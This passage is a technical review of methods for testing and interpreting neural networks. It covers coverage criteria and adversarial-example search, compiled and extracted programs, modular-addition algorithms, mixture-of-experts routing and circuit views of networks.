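In their paper on concolic testing, Sun and colleagues write that a program has a set of execution paths and that a network "similarly" has a set of activation patterns. They accept that a realistic network has far too many patterns to cover, so they use coverage criteria to choose which ones to look for.

The word "concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". Concrete runs are cheap but may keep following the same paths, while symbolic analysis can aim for a particular path but is slow. The method alternates between them:

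1. Run the tests collected so far, which may be a single image, and list the goals they haven't met, such as switching on a certain unit.
2. Choose the goal that some test came closest to meeting. For a unit that is always off, this depends on how close its input z came to zero, adjusted for the typical size of values in its layer.
3. Take that test's on/off pattern, keep it the same in all earlier layers, and flip the chosen unit.
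4. Solve for an input that produces the new pattern. Because the pattern is fixed, every condition is a linear inequality, and a standard technique called linear programming can find the input that changes the original image least.
5. Keep the new input if it is close enough to an image with a known label, and repeat.

In the XOR network, the inputs nearest to (0,0) that switch on h2 lie just beyond (0.5, 0.5). XOR has no correct answer for these inputs, which shows why the last step is needed.

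At the end, the tool compares the network's label for each new input with the label of the nearest known image. If the labels differ, the input is an adversarial example, meaning a small change to the image has changed the network's answer.

On an MNIST classifier, Sun and colleagues' method reached 97.6% neuron coverage starting from a single image. DeepXplore reached 81% to 83% but finished in seconds. The share of adversarial examples depended heavily on how Sun and colleagues measured the size of a change. With neuron coverage as the goal, the share was 13.93% when they limited how much any one pixel could change and 0.53% when they limited how many pixels could change.

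These results don't show that reaching new patterns exposed the errors. The search looks for the smallest change that meets a goal, and small changes to labelled images can produce adversarial examples. Sun and colleagues didn't compare these criteria with random changes of the same size. The adversarial share is also a poor way to compare criteria. For the same criterion, sign-sign coverage, it was 0.02% in this study's MNIST classifier, but 5.8% to 18.9% in the ten MNIST networks of *Testing Deep Neural Networks*.

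### The same code for every input

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains why an ordinary coverage tool is not enough for testing a neural network. The network's software mostly multiplies matrices and applies the same function to every entry. It contains many if-statements, but many of these depend on the sizes of the matrices, which are the same for every input. The software will therefore often run the same lines and take the same branches for two images even if the network gives them different labels, so branch coverage may be almost the same after a thousand images as after one.

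This objection applies to the code, while the proof about activation patterns applies to the function that the code computes. A ReLU unit has two linear cases whether or not the processor executes a jump to choose between them. But the objection does show that a tester can't read a network's paths off its source code. The tester has to decide what counts as a branch, and the criteria above are different definitions of one.

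Odena and Goodfellow's tool randomly changes inputs and keeps a changed input for further changes if its activation vector is far enough from every vector stored so far. For this vector, they often needed only the output scores or the layer before them. They chose not to use branches, so in the terms of the first section, the tool searches for new states rather than new paths.

The TensorFuzz paper tests its tool on an MNIST classifier with a deliberately flawed loss function. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in MNIST triggered a numerical error. The tool quickly found inputs that did, in several networks with different random starting weights. Testers can therefore find software faults in a network without treating its activations as a path.

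### How easily tests reach full coverage

Odena and Goodfellow also report, crediting Sun, Huang and Kroening, that 25 random MNIST test images bring neuron coverage close to 100%. This is unsurprising, because if a unit is on for 20% of images, the chance that 25 random images all leave it off is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. In an ordinary program, coverage helps testers find branches that rarely run, such as those handling errors that occur once in a million runs, but most units in a network turn on far more often than that.

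Usman and colleagues measured coverage on standard test sets for three networks. LeNet-1 classifies MNIST digits, ResNet20 classifies CIFAR-10 images, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. For sign-sign coverage, they allowed groups of units in place of single units.

| Criterion | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
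| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31% | 99% | 62% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 24% | 14% | 53% |
| Multisection, 10 sections | 95% | 99% | 62% |
| Multisection, 1,000 sections | 60% | 71% | 44% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.9% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 5.8% | 25% | 28% |

The same 10,000 images cover 99% of ResNet20 at one threshold and 14% at another, so a coverage figure means little without its settings. Low coverage also doesn't show whether better tests could switch on the remaining units or whether no realistic input can. For example, about a third of TinyTaxiNet's units were never on in 7,386 test images.

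### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Researchers soon questioned whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. Li and colleagues titled their 2019 paper *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. According to a critical review by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues from January 2026, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that increasing neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and can coincide with finding fewer faults. The review is mainly about a newer criterion called NLC.

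Yuan and colleagues proposed NLC in 2023 to avoid dividing continuous activations into arbitrary sections. For each layer, it takes the covariance of every pair of units across the tests and averages the absolute values. The total over all layers is

NLC = Σ_l (1/m_l²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

where m_l is the number of units in layer l. Because NLC measures how widely the activations spread, it too is closer to the state analogy than to the path analogy.

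To compare criteria, Yuan and colleagues built test sets that they thought any good criterion should rank in a certain order. They made noisy copies of 100 images to build one set of 10,000 images, the same size as the real test set, and another of 100,000. They expected the real test set to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. They also changed 1,000 test images as an adversarial attack would, but without altering the network's answers, and expected these to score below the real test set. Only NLC ranked all the sets as expected.

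Kim and colleagues object that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage criterion. Adding tests can lower the score. For example, if two tests give a unit activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times and found that the lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. The last layer contributed over 89% of the total score in every network they tested, so the score barely reflects the other layers. NLC also has no maximum score, so testers can't tell when they have tested enough.

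The review also challenges the expected rankings. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier using typical developer mistakes. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them, and a version of it with harmless adversarial changes detected 46. This is weak evidence that the changed images are better tests, because the difference is only two faults and the researchers seem to have changed the whole test set rather than a tenth of it. But it undermines the assumption that such images must be worse. A test set that concentrates on difficult cases can find many faults even if it covers little.

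Criteria that count discrete goals don't have NLC's problems. Once a test has switched a unit on, that unit stays covered whatever tests follow, and the order of the tests doesn't affect the final count. This gives testers one reason to keep dividing a network's behaviour into discrete steps, even where the network changes smoothly.

### Language models

The most recent large study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026), tested seven criteria on six language models, the largest a Llama model with 7 billion weights. The criteria were neuron coverage, multisection coverage, boundary coverage, a version of boundary coverage that checks only the upper limit, two versions of NLC, and a criterion based on statistical dependence between units in neighbouring layers. The study used four classification tasks and two text generation tasks.

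#### Errors compared with harmless typos

Ren and colleagues added a control to a common test of coverage criteria. Earlier studies had often added adversarial examples to a test set and taken the rise in coverage as a sign that the criterion detects errors, but any new input might raise coverage. For classification, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They made 5,000 adversarial versions with small edits that changed the model's answer, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". As the control, they made 5,000 versions with similar edits that left the answer unchanged, such as "Htow" for "How".

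Adding the adversarial texts raised boundary coverage by 0.221 on average in the decoder models (the type that includes GPT-2 and Llama), while the harmless edits raised it by 0.216. Across all criteria and model types, the adversarial texts added only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. The paper gives this figure as both 0.28 and 0.32, but the values in its table work out to 0.23.

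The difference is small but probably real, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 cases that Ren and colleagues tested. The average also hides differences between criteria, because some have much smaller values than others. In decoder models, the criterion based on dependence between units rose by 0.006 with adversarial texts and by 0.001 with harmless ones, and its difference was significant in all three types of model. This criterion might therefore be more sensitive to errors than the overall average suggests, though rounding error could be large relative to values this small.

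#### Variety and balance

Coverage tracked the variety of a test set better. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with sets made of slightly altered copies, and the criteria ranked them as expected in 44 of 55 cases. The two versions of NLC accounted for six of the 11 failures. The experiment used the kind of ranking that Kim and colleagues had criticised, so it shows only how well coverage matches one idea of variety.

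They also compared three sets of texts: 2,500 from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. The criteria ranked these sets in the expected order in 30 of 33 cases. In the encoder model BERT, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 59.0% for the 2,500 texts, 67.5% for the 5,000 from one class, and 83.0% for the 5,000 from two classes.

Texts from a second class switched on units that extra texts from the first class had not. This fits with Davel and colleagues' finding that on/off states reveal the class, and with class separation generally. However, Ren and colleagues didn't repeat the test on an untrained model, and texts from two classes also differ in vocabulary.

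#### Using coverage to find errors

In the last experiment, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a search. They started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. If an altered text raised coverage, they kept it and altered it again.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
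| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Upper boundary only | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage made no clear difference, since a gap of 15 could easily arise by chance. Using all three criteria produced 29% more adversarial texts than unguided changes did. This is the study's best evidence for coverage, but repeated editing could also explain it. The unguided search seems to have altered only the original texts, while the guided search could alter the same text repeatedly, and the model is more likely to change its answer after more edits. Using all three criteria also keeps the most texts for further editing, because a text is kept if any one of them rises. A fair control would keep the same number of altered texts, chosen at random.

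Ren and colleagues also don't report how long the unguided search took. The search guided by all three criteria took about 265 seconds on the classification tasks and over two hours on text generation. A tester might find more errors by using that time to try extra random changes.

### Which criteria bear on the path analogy

Most of this evidence is about criteria that don't record paths. Neuron coverage treats every unit separately, so a single test can cover all the units of a network with many activation patterns, as (1,1) does for the XOR network. For the language models, Ren and colleagues also averaged each unit's activation over all the tokens in a text. A unit that is strongly on for one word and off for the rest may then count as off, and the average no longer shows which units were on together for any word. The weak results are a good reason to distrust these criteria as error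 detectors, but hardly evidence against reading activation patterns as paths.

Some criteria come closer to covering paths, but they require a lot of computation. DeepPath, from 2019, follows chains of units through successive layers and treats every combination of on and off along each chain as a goal to cover. Three layers of 1,000 units have a billion chains with eight combinations each, or eight billion goals. Ren and colleagues left this criterion out because of the computation it requires, and they also left out sign-sign coverage and another path criterion. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* describes an even stricter criterion that requires a test for every activation pattern, and compares it to covering every path of a program.

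That strictest criterion might be of little use even with unlimited computing power. Davel and colleagues found that nearly every image has its own pattern in the early layers. Almost any new image would therefore add a new pattern, and coverage would measure little more than the number of tests. Two inputs with the same pattern can also belong to different classes, so one correct answer doesn't show that the network handles every input with that pattern correctly.

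Programs also have the second problem, since a test can follow a faulty path with values that happen to give the right result. But a mistake in a program is often a single wrong line, and running that line may reveal it. A network's wrong answer may come from many weights that are each slightly off, and the network uses the same weights for inputs it handles correctly. Reaching a new pattern is then less likely to expose a mistake than reaching a new line of code, even though both describe the computation exactly.

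A direct test of the analogy would compare two sets of inputs, equal in number and edited to the same degree. One set would be chosen to reach new combinations of units and the other at random. Faulty networks like those Kim and colleagues made would provide known mistakes to find. If the first set exposed more of these mistakes, activation patterns would be useful as paths for testing, whether or not anyone could read them.

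## Networks whose program or routing is known

An interpretation of a trained network is hard to check because nobody knows what program, if any, the network contains. Researchers can avoid this problem by converting a program they wrote into weights, training a network on a task small enough to work out completely, or building in a component that chooses which parts of the network run. They can then check whether the program appears in the activations as a path, as state, or as neither.

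### Olah's reverse-engineering argument

Companies usually distribute software in compiled form, as machine instructions without the variable names and comments that the programmers wrote. Reverse engineers work out from these instructions what the program does. Olah argues that people who study the insides of neural networks face nearly the same task:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
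| Compiled program | Weights and biases |
| Processor that runs it | Network architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Unit or feature direction |

The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a network by checking its response to every kind of input. Software reverse engineers get around the same problem by reading the code. A network's weights are also a finite description of its computation, even if there are hundreds of billions of them.

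A reader has to know what the description acts on to understand it. The statement y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so its meaning depends on what both activations represent. Compiled programs don't label their variables and may not show where one ends in memory and the next begins, so a reverse engineer has to divide the memory into pieces that make sense separately. Olah concludes that dividing activations into such pieces is arguably the central task, and more basic than finding modules. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but it would be much harder if its memory had no coherent variables.

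This argument supports the state analogy but doesn't need the path analogy. Everything Olah says applies to a program that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, which has instructions, memory and variables but no branches. The argument also doesn't prove that networks have variables. Programmers think in variables and compilers keep much of that structure, whereas training only has to reduce the network's errors.

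### From source code to activations

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a small language designed to match the parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP block, and an operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

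```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The second line selects each position and those before it, and the third averages is_x over them. For the tokens x, a, c, x, the compiled network holds these values:

| Variable | x | a | c | x | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | First MLP block |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Second attention block |

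The residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. Tracr reserves separate directions for each variable, so anyone with the labels can read the program's state from the activations. The steps run in the same order for every input. The comparison in the first line could start a branch in an ordinary program, but here its result is stored as a 0 or 1.

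Knowing the program can also show what a measurement misses. A linear probe for "this token is x" would score 100% on the input, because one of the twelve numbers there already marks every "x". The network doesn't compute is_x until the first MLP block, so the probe would show that the classes are separable but not where the program distinguishes them.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections of RASP programs for testing interpretability methods, with 121 and 86 programs. The cluster-path method could be tested on networks compiled from these programs, since the correct states are known.

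Lindner and colleagues consider success on compiled networks a minimum requirement, because these networks are much tidier than trained ones. To make compiled networks more realistic, they trained a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. They also penalised departures from the original network's layer outputs. The network above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14.

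A compressed sorting network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. The original stored each token's target position as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the right place, so different target positions form separate clusters. The compressed network seems to have stored the target position as one number, which would put the positions along a line. A variable can therefore look discrete or graded depending on how the network encodes it, even when the task is the same.

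### An if-statement that runs both branches

Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, compile conditionals into networks. One of their programs takes a picture of a handwritten digit and turns it into a 1 unless it already is one:

```
if one(image) then image else toOne(image)
```

Here "one" and "toOne" are small networks that learn from examples, and the programmer supplies only the conditional. The compiler represents "true" as (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1). If the check outputs (b₁, b₂), the conditional becomes

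output = b₁ · image + b₂ · toOne(image).

For a picture of a 7, a correct check outputs (0, 1). The network computes both outcomes, then multiplies the unchanged picture by 0 and the transformed one by 1. If the check outputs (0.2, 0.8), the result is a blend of the two pictures, which the ordinary program cannot produce. This blending helps training because a small change in the check changes the output smoothly.

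The same researchers extend the method to loops in *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons* (2025). To blur a picture n times, the compiled network computes the picture after zero blurs, one blur, two blurs and so on, up to a fixed limit, and takes a weighted sum of the results. If n is definite, all the weight goes to the picture blurred n times. The researchers prove that if a program is complete and returns a number or a true/false answer, the compiled version returns exactly the vector for that value, even though only the original program takes different branches for different inputs.

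A ReLU network can suppress an outcome in another way. Suppose p and q lie between 0 and 10, and a flag c is 1 to choose p and 0 to choose q. Then

ReLU(p − 10(1 − c)) + ReLU(q − 10c)

gives the right value. With p = 3, q = 8 and c = 1, the two terms are 3 and 0. With c = 0, they are 0 and 8. The on/off pattern now shows which outcome the network used. In the version with b₁ and b₂, the conditional contains no ReLU, and the choice appears only in the values of those two numbers. The same if-statement can therefore appear as a path in one network and as state in another.

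Good performance doesn't show that a network uses the intended program either. In the blurring task, the researchers compared the compiled loop with a version that had the same input and output sizes but random weights. Both versions learned to blur each digit the right number of times, while an ordinary convolutional network blurred the digits more uniformly. The benefit didn't require the correct loop, so most of it seems to have come from how the loop's inputs were set up.

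### Programs extracted from trained networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, worked in the opposite direction, turning trained networks into Python code. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state after each. Their method, MIPS, searches for a very small network that solves each task perfectly. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden states to simplify the weights, matches the states to bits or whole numbers, and looks for short formulas that describe the updates.

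In a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters. MIPS matched them to the four combinations of two bits and produced this program, lightly tidied here:

```
a = 0; b = 0
for c, d in zip(s, t):
    a, b = b ^ c ^ d, b + c + d > 1
    output a
```

The symbol ^ means "exclusive or", a is the output bit and b is the carry. To add 3 and 1, the program reads the bit pairs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0), starting with the lowest. The state (a, b) moves from (0,0) to (0,1), stays there for a step, and ends at (1,0). The outputs are 0, 0 and 1, which is 4 in binary with the lowest bit first.

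A cluster path would describe this network accurately, because each cluster is a state of the program and the rule for moving between states is known. This is much stronger evidence than *PathFinder* had for its recurrent network, because k-means returns clusters for any data. The result still fits the state analogy better than the path analogy, since the program follows the same instructions at every step and only the two stored bits change.

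MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the other 30 are failures to extract a program. At least 15 of the 32 solved tasks only involve recalling, adding or subtracting numbers in the list, which requires no branches. MIPS failed on some tasks because the hidden states were too noisy to match to exact whole numbers, and on others, such as finding whether 0 or 1 is more common in a list, because the network used continuous values.

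The extracted program also depends on the choice of coordinates. For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS produced either a program full of constants such as 190 and 483 or one that simply stores five numbers and adds them, depending on whether it had simplified the network first. Michaud and colleagues proved that the Python program for binary addition is correct for all binary numbers, but their evidence that the network does the same is its perfect score on test samples.

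Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, similarly rewrite a whole small transformer as a RASP program, then use interventions to find a small part of it that is enough to do the task. When a transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in training, they often recovered a simple program from it. The interventions make this better evidence than prediction alone, but the tasks were still algorithmic, with short solutions.

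### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known learned algorithm adds numbers modulo 113, so the count starts again at 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Researchers trained a small transformer on about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network did the addition.

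The network represents each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the network does this with the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

To score a possible answer c, it compares the resulting angle with the angle for c:

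cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c).

This is 1 when c is the correct answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 20, the answer 7 scores 1. But with k = 1, the wrong answer 8 scores 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from several frequencies. If it also used k = 40, the answer 8 would score −0.61 at that frequency, and its total would be about 0.39, compared with 2 for the correct answer.

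This is clearly an algorithm, with intermediate values and steps that work on pairs the network has never seen. Researchers have tested it by changing parts of the network. Lindner and colleagues report that Nanda and colleagues replaced some components with idealised versions and found that this could even improve performance.

The algorithm has no meaningful branches, though. A programmer would probably write "if the sum is 113 or more, subtract 113", which sends the sums 112 and 113 down different paths. The network doesn't need this test because the waves repeat. Its ReLU units switch on and off, but they can help compute the products in the identities without separating any cases. A product can be written as a difference of squares, uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4, and a few linear pieces can approximate a square, as in Aytekin's small network. In such an approximation, the units switch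 where one line segment meets the next.

The algorithm also explains how the classes separate. The 12,769 possible pairs fall into 113 classes, one for each answer. After the network adds the angles, all 113 pairs with the same answer land on the same point of the circle. A straight line can separate any one of these points from the others, so every class is linearly separable from the rest. But the network had already separated its training pairs when it was only memorising them, so class separation on training data couldn't have revealed the change from memorising to calculating.

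### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the path is literal. The model has several alternative blocks, called experts, in place of a single MLP block, and a small router chooses which of them to run for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the standard design. The router multiplies the token's representation x by a matrix to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into weights gᵢ. The layer runs only the experts with the highest weights and outputs

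y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x),

where the sum covers the chosen experts and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Such models can use as little as 2% to 15% of their weights on each input.

The router has the same form as a classifier's output layer, so the borders between experts are flat in the layer's representation space. The output can jump at these borders, unlike the output of a plain ReLU network. If expert j replaces expert i when both have weight g, the output changes by g · (Eⱼ(x) − Eᵢ(x)), which usually isn't zero. The choice of expert also affects the output by design, whereas switching the apparent exception handler in GPT-2 Small changed almost nothing.

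A path can be known exactly and still be hard to interpret. A layer that runs 8 of its 64 experts has about 4.4 billion possible combinations. Lasy and colleagues note that earlier studies struggled to find the specialization people often imagine, with one expert for medicine and another for mathematics. They propose that each expert instead handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics, like a polysemantic unit.

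#### How many topics an expert covers

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and k-means sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups. They expected the features of an expert that covered only one topic to fall into a single group. On average, each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, while random assignment would give about 16.6.

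The experts are clearly not random collections, but they are closer to random than to a single group. This is good evidence against very narrow experts but weaker evidence against broad ones, because an expert in medicine could have features in separate groups for anatomy, diseases and drugs. Measuring how similar an expert's groups are to each other would help test for broad experts. The routing is also evidence against broad topics, because each expert received roughly the same mix of sources, such as web pages and code, as the data as a whole.

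Lasy and colleagues also had a language model write an explanation of each expert from its features, then tested how well the explanation predicted the router's choices. The average score was 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for explanations based on which tokens the expert usually receives. The tokens therefore explain part of the routing and features that depend on context explain more, but much of it remains unexplained.

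#### Meaning, topic and surface form

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives an example of how context changes a word's routing. The word "bank" went to mostly different experts in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The two sets of experts overlapped by 14.3% at the first two routing steps and 33.3% at the third, and the shared experts seemed to handle grammar. The paper concludes that routing depends on meaning and not position.

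"Bank" is the third word in both phrases, so position can't explain the difference in routing, but the neighbouring words might. Testing this requires measuring how much the experts overlap between two different phrases about rivers. If that overlap is also about 14%, the routing responds to the surrounding words in general and may not distinguish the two meanings of "bank". A single word in two phrases is also weak evidence of how common the effect is.

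How closely experts follow meaning seems to depend on training. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compared a router designed to be interpretable with an ordinary linear one. In a model with 256 experts per layer, experts in an early layer specialised in recognisable categories of meaning and grammar. The ordinary router produced groups of similar quality when the researchers trained it the same way, so they credit the training method for the specialisation.

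The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models that route whole inputs tend to group experts by topic or text structure, while those that route each token separately develop finer specialisations. The studies above all looked at individual tokens, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could send whole documents to different experts by topic.

### Networks as circuits

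In computer science, a circuit is a set of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, wired together so that the outputs of some are the inputs of others. A circuit can do the work of an if-statement. With true/false values, "if c then p else q" becomes

(c AND p) OR ((NOT c) AND q).

Every gate in a circuit produces a value for every input, and the gates suppress the unwanted outcome, as in the compiled conditional. A circuit therefore has no path that varies with the input, even when it computes the same function as a program with many branches.

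In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) find such gates in small trained networks by looking at which weights are positive, negative or zero. An AND gate can be a single unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is also the second hidden unit of the XOR network. Adler and colleagues argue that networks spread each gate over several units, which they call the gate's code, and that different gates share units.

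In one constructed example, units 4 and 10 both compute x₃ AND x₆. Suppose unit 4 also helps compute x₂ AND x₄. If x₂ and x₃ are both 1 and the other inputs are 0, unit 4 receives 1 + 1 − 1 and switches on, although neither AND is true. Unit 10 stays off, so a later layer can use both units to detect that x₃ AND x₆ is false.

Adler and colleagues found these codes much more often than expected by chance in networks trained on logical formulas. As the formulas grew, the networks could no longer fit enough codes without too much overlap, and accuracy collapsed. Because the method reads the weights, it can recover the whole computation without running the network on any inputs. Most of the evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer, and Adler and colleagues describe their work on deeper ones as preliminary. Their suggestion that this kind of logic is central to more complex networks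 is speculative.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that deep learning works because training in effect searches for simple programs that explain the data. Furman calls a solution a program if it is built from simple pieces that each work on a few inputs. This definition includes circuits, so the claim could be true even if no network had meaningful branches.

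The main direct evidence comes from the modular-addition network and similar cases in which researchers have found an algorithm. Furman also argues that networks couldn't learn arbitrary functions of many inputs without an enormous number of weights, so the tasks they do learn must have some structure. Networks can efficiently represent any efficient circuit, so composed steps are a natural candidate for that structure. This is plausible, but the argument about size doesn't rule out other kinds of structure.

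One of several objections from readers of the essay was that a network's weights, together with the code that runs them, are already a program. All networks of the same size have programs of about the same length, so training can't be a search for the shortest one. On this view, Furman should talk about simple functions instead of short programs. If a lookup table and the circle algorithm compute the same function, they give the same answers, however different they are inside.

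Furman replied that there is an intermediate level, the "effective program", between the weights and the function. For instance, some units may never switch on, so a large network works like a smaller one. Training also depends on the weights. Two networks that compute the same function have the same error, but a small change to the weights can affect them differently, so they may diverge with further training. This is a good reason to distinguish the algorithm from the function. But Furman concedes that nobody has yet defined an effective program precisely, which makes the claim hard to test.

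Another objection is that training fails to find some short programs. One reader recalled an experiment in which a network had to combine the answers to k simple image questions with exclusive or. Without the intermediate answers, it stopped learning at around k = 4, but with them it could reach k = 20. Furman agreed and added the example of pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but produce outputs that look random. If training could learn them efficiently, it could also break much of modern cryptography. For training to succeed, therefore, a short program must exist and gradual improvements must lead to it.

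The clean examples may also be exceptions, since researchers have fully explained very few networks. Furman answers that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. Someone who examined single transistors in a games console would have trouble finding the game's subroutines, although the console certainly runs a program. This is a fair defence against the conclusion that no program exists, but someone could defend the hypothesis in the same way even if most networks contained nothing like a program.
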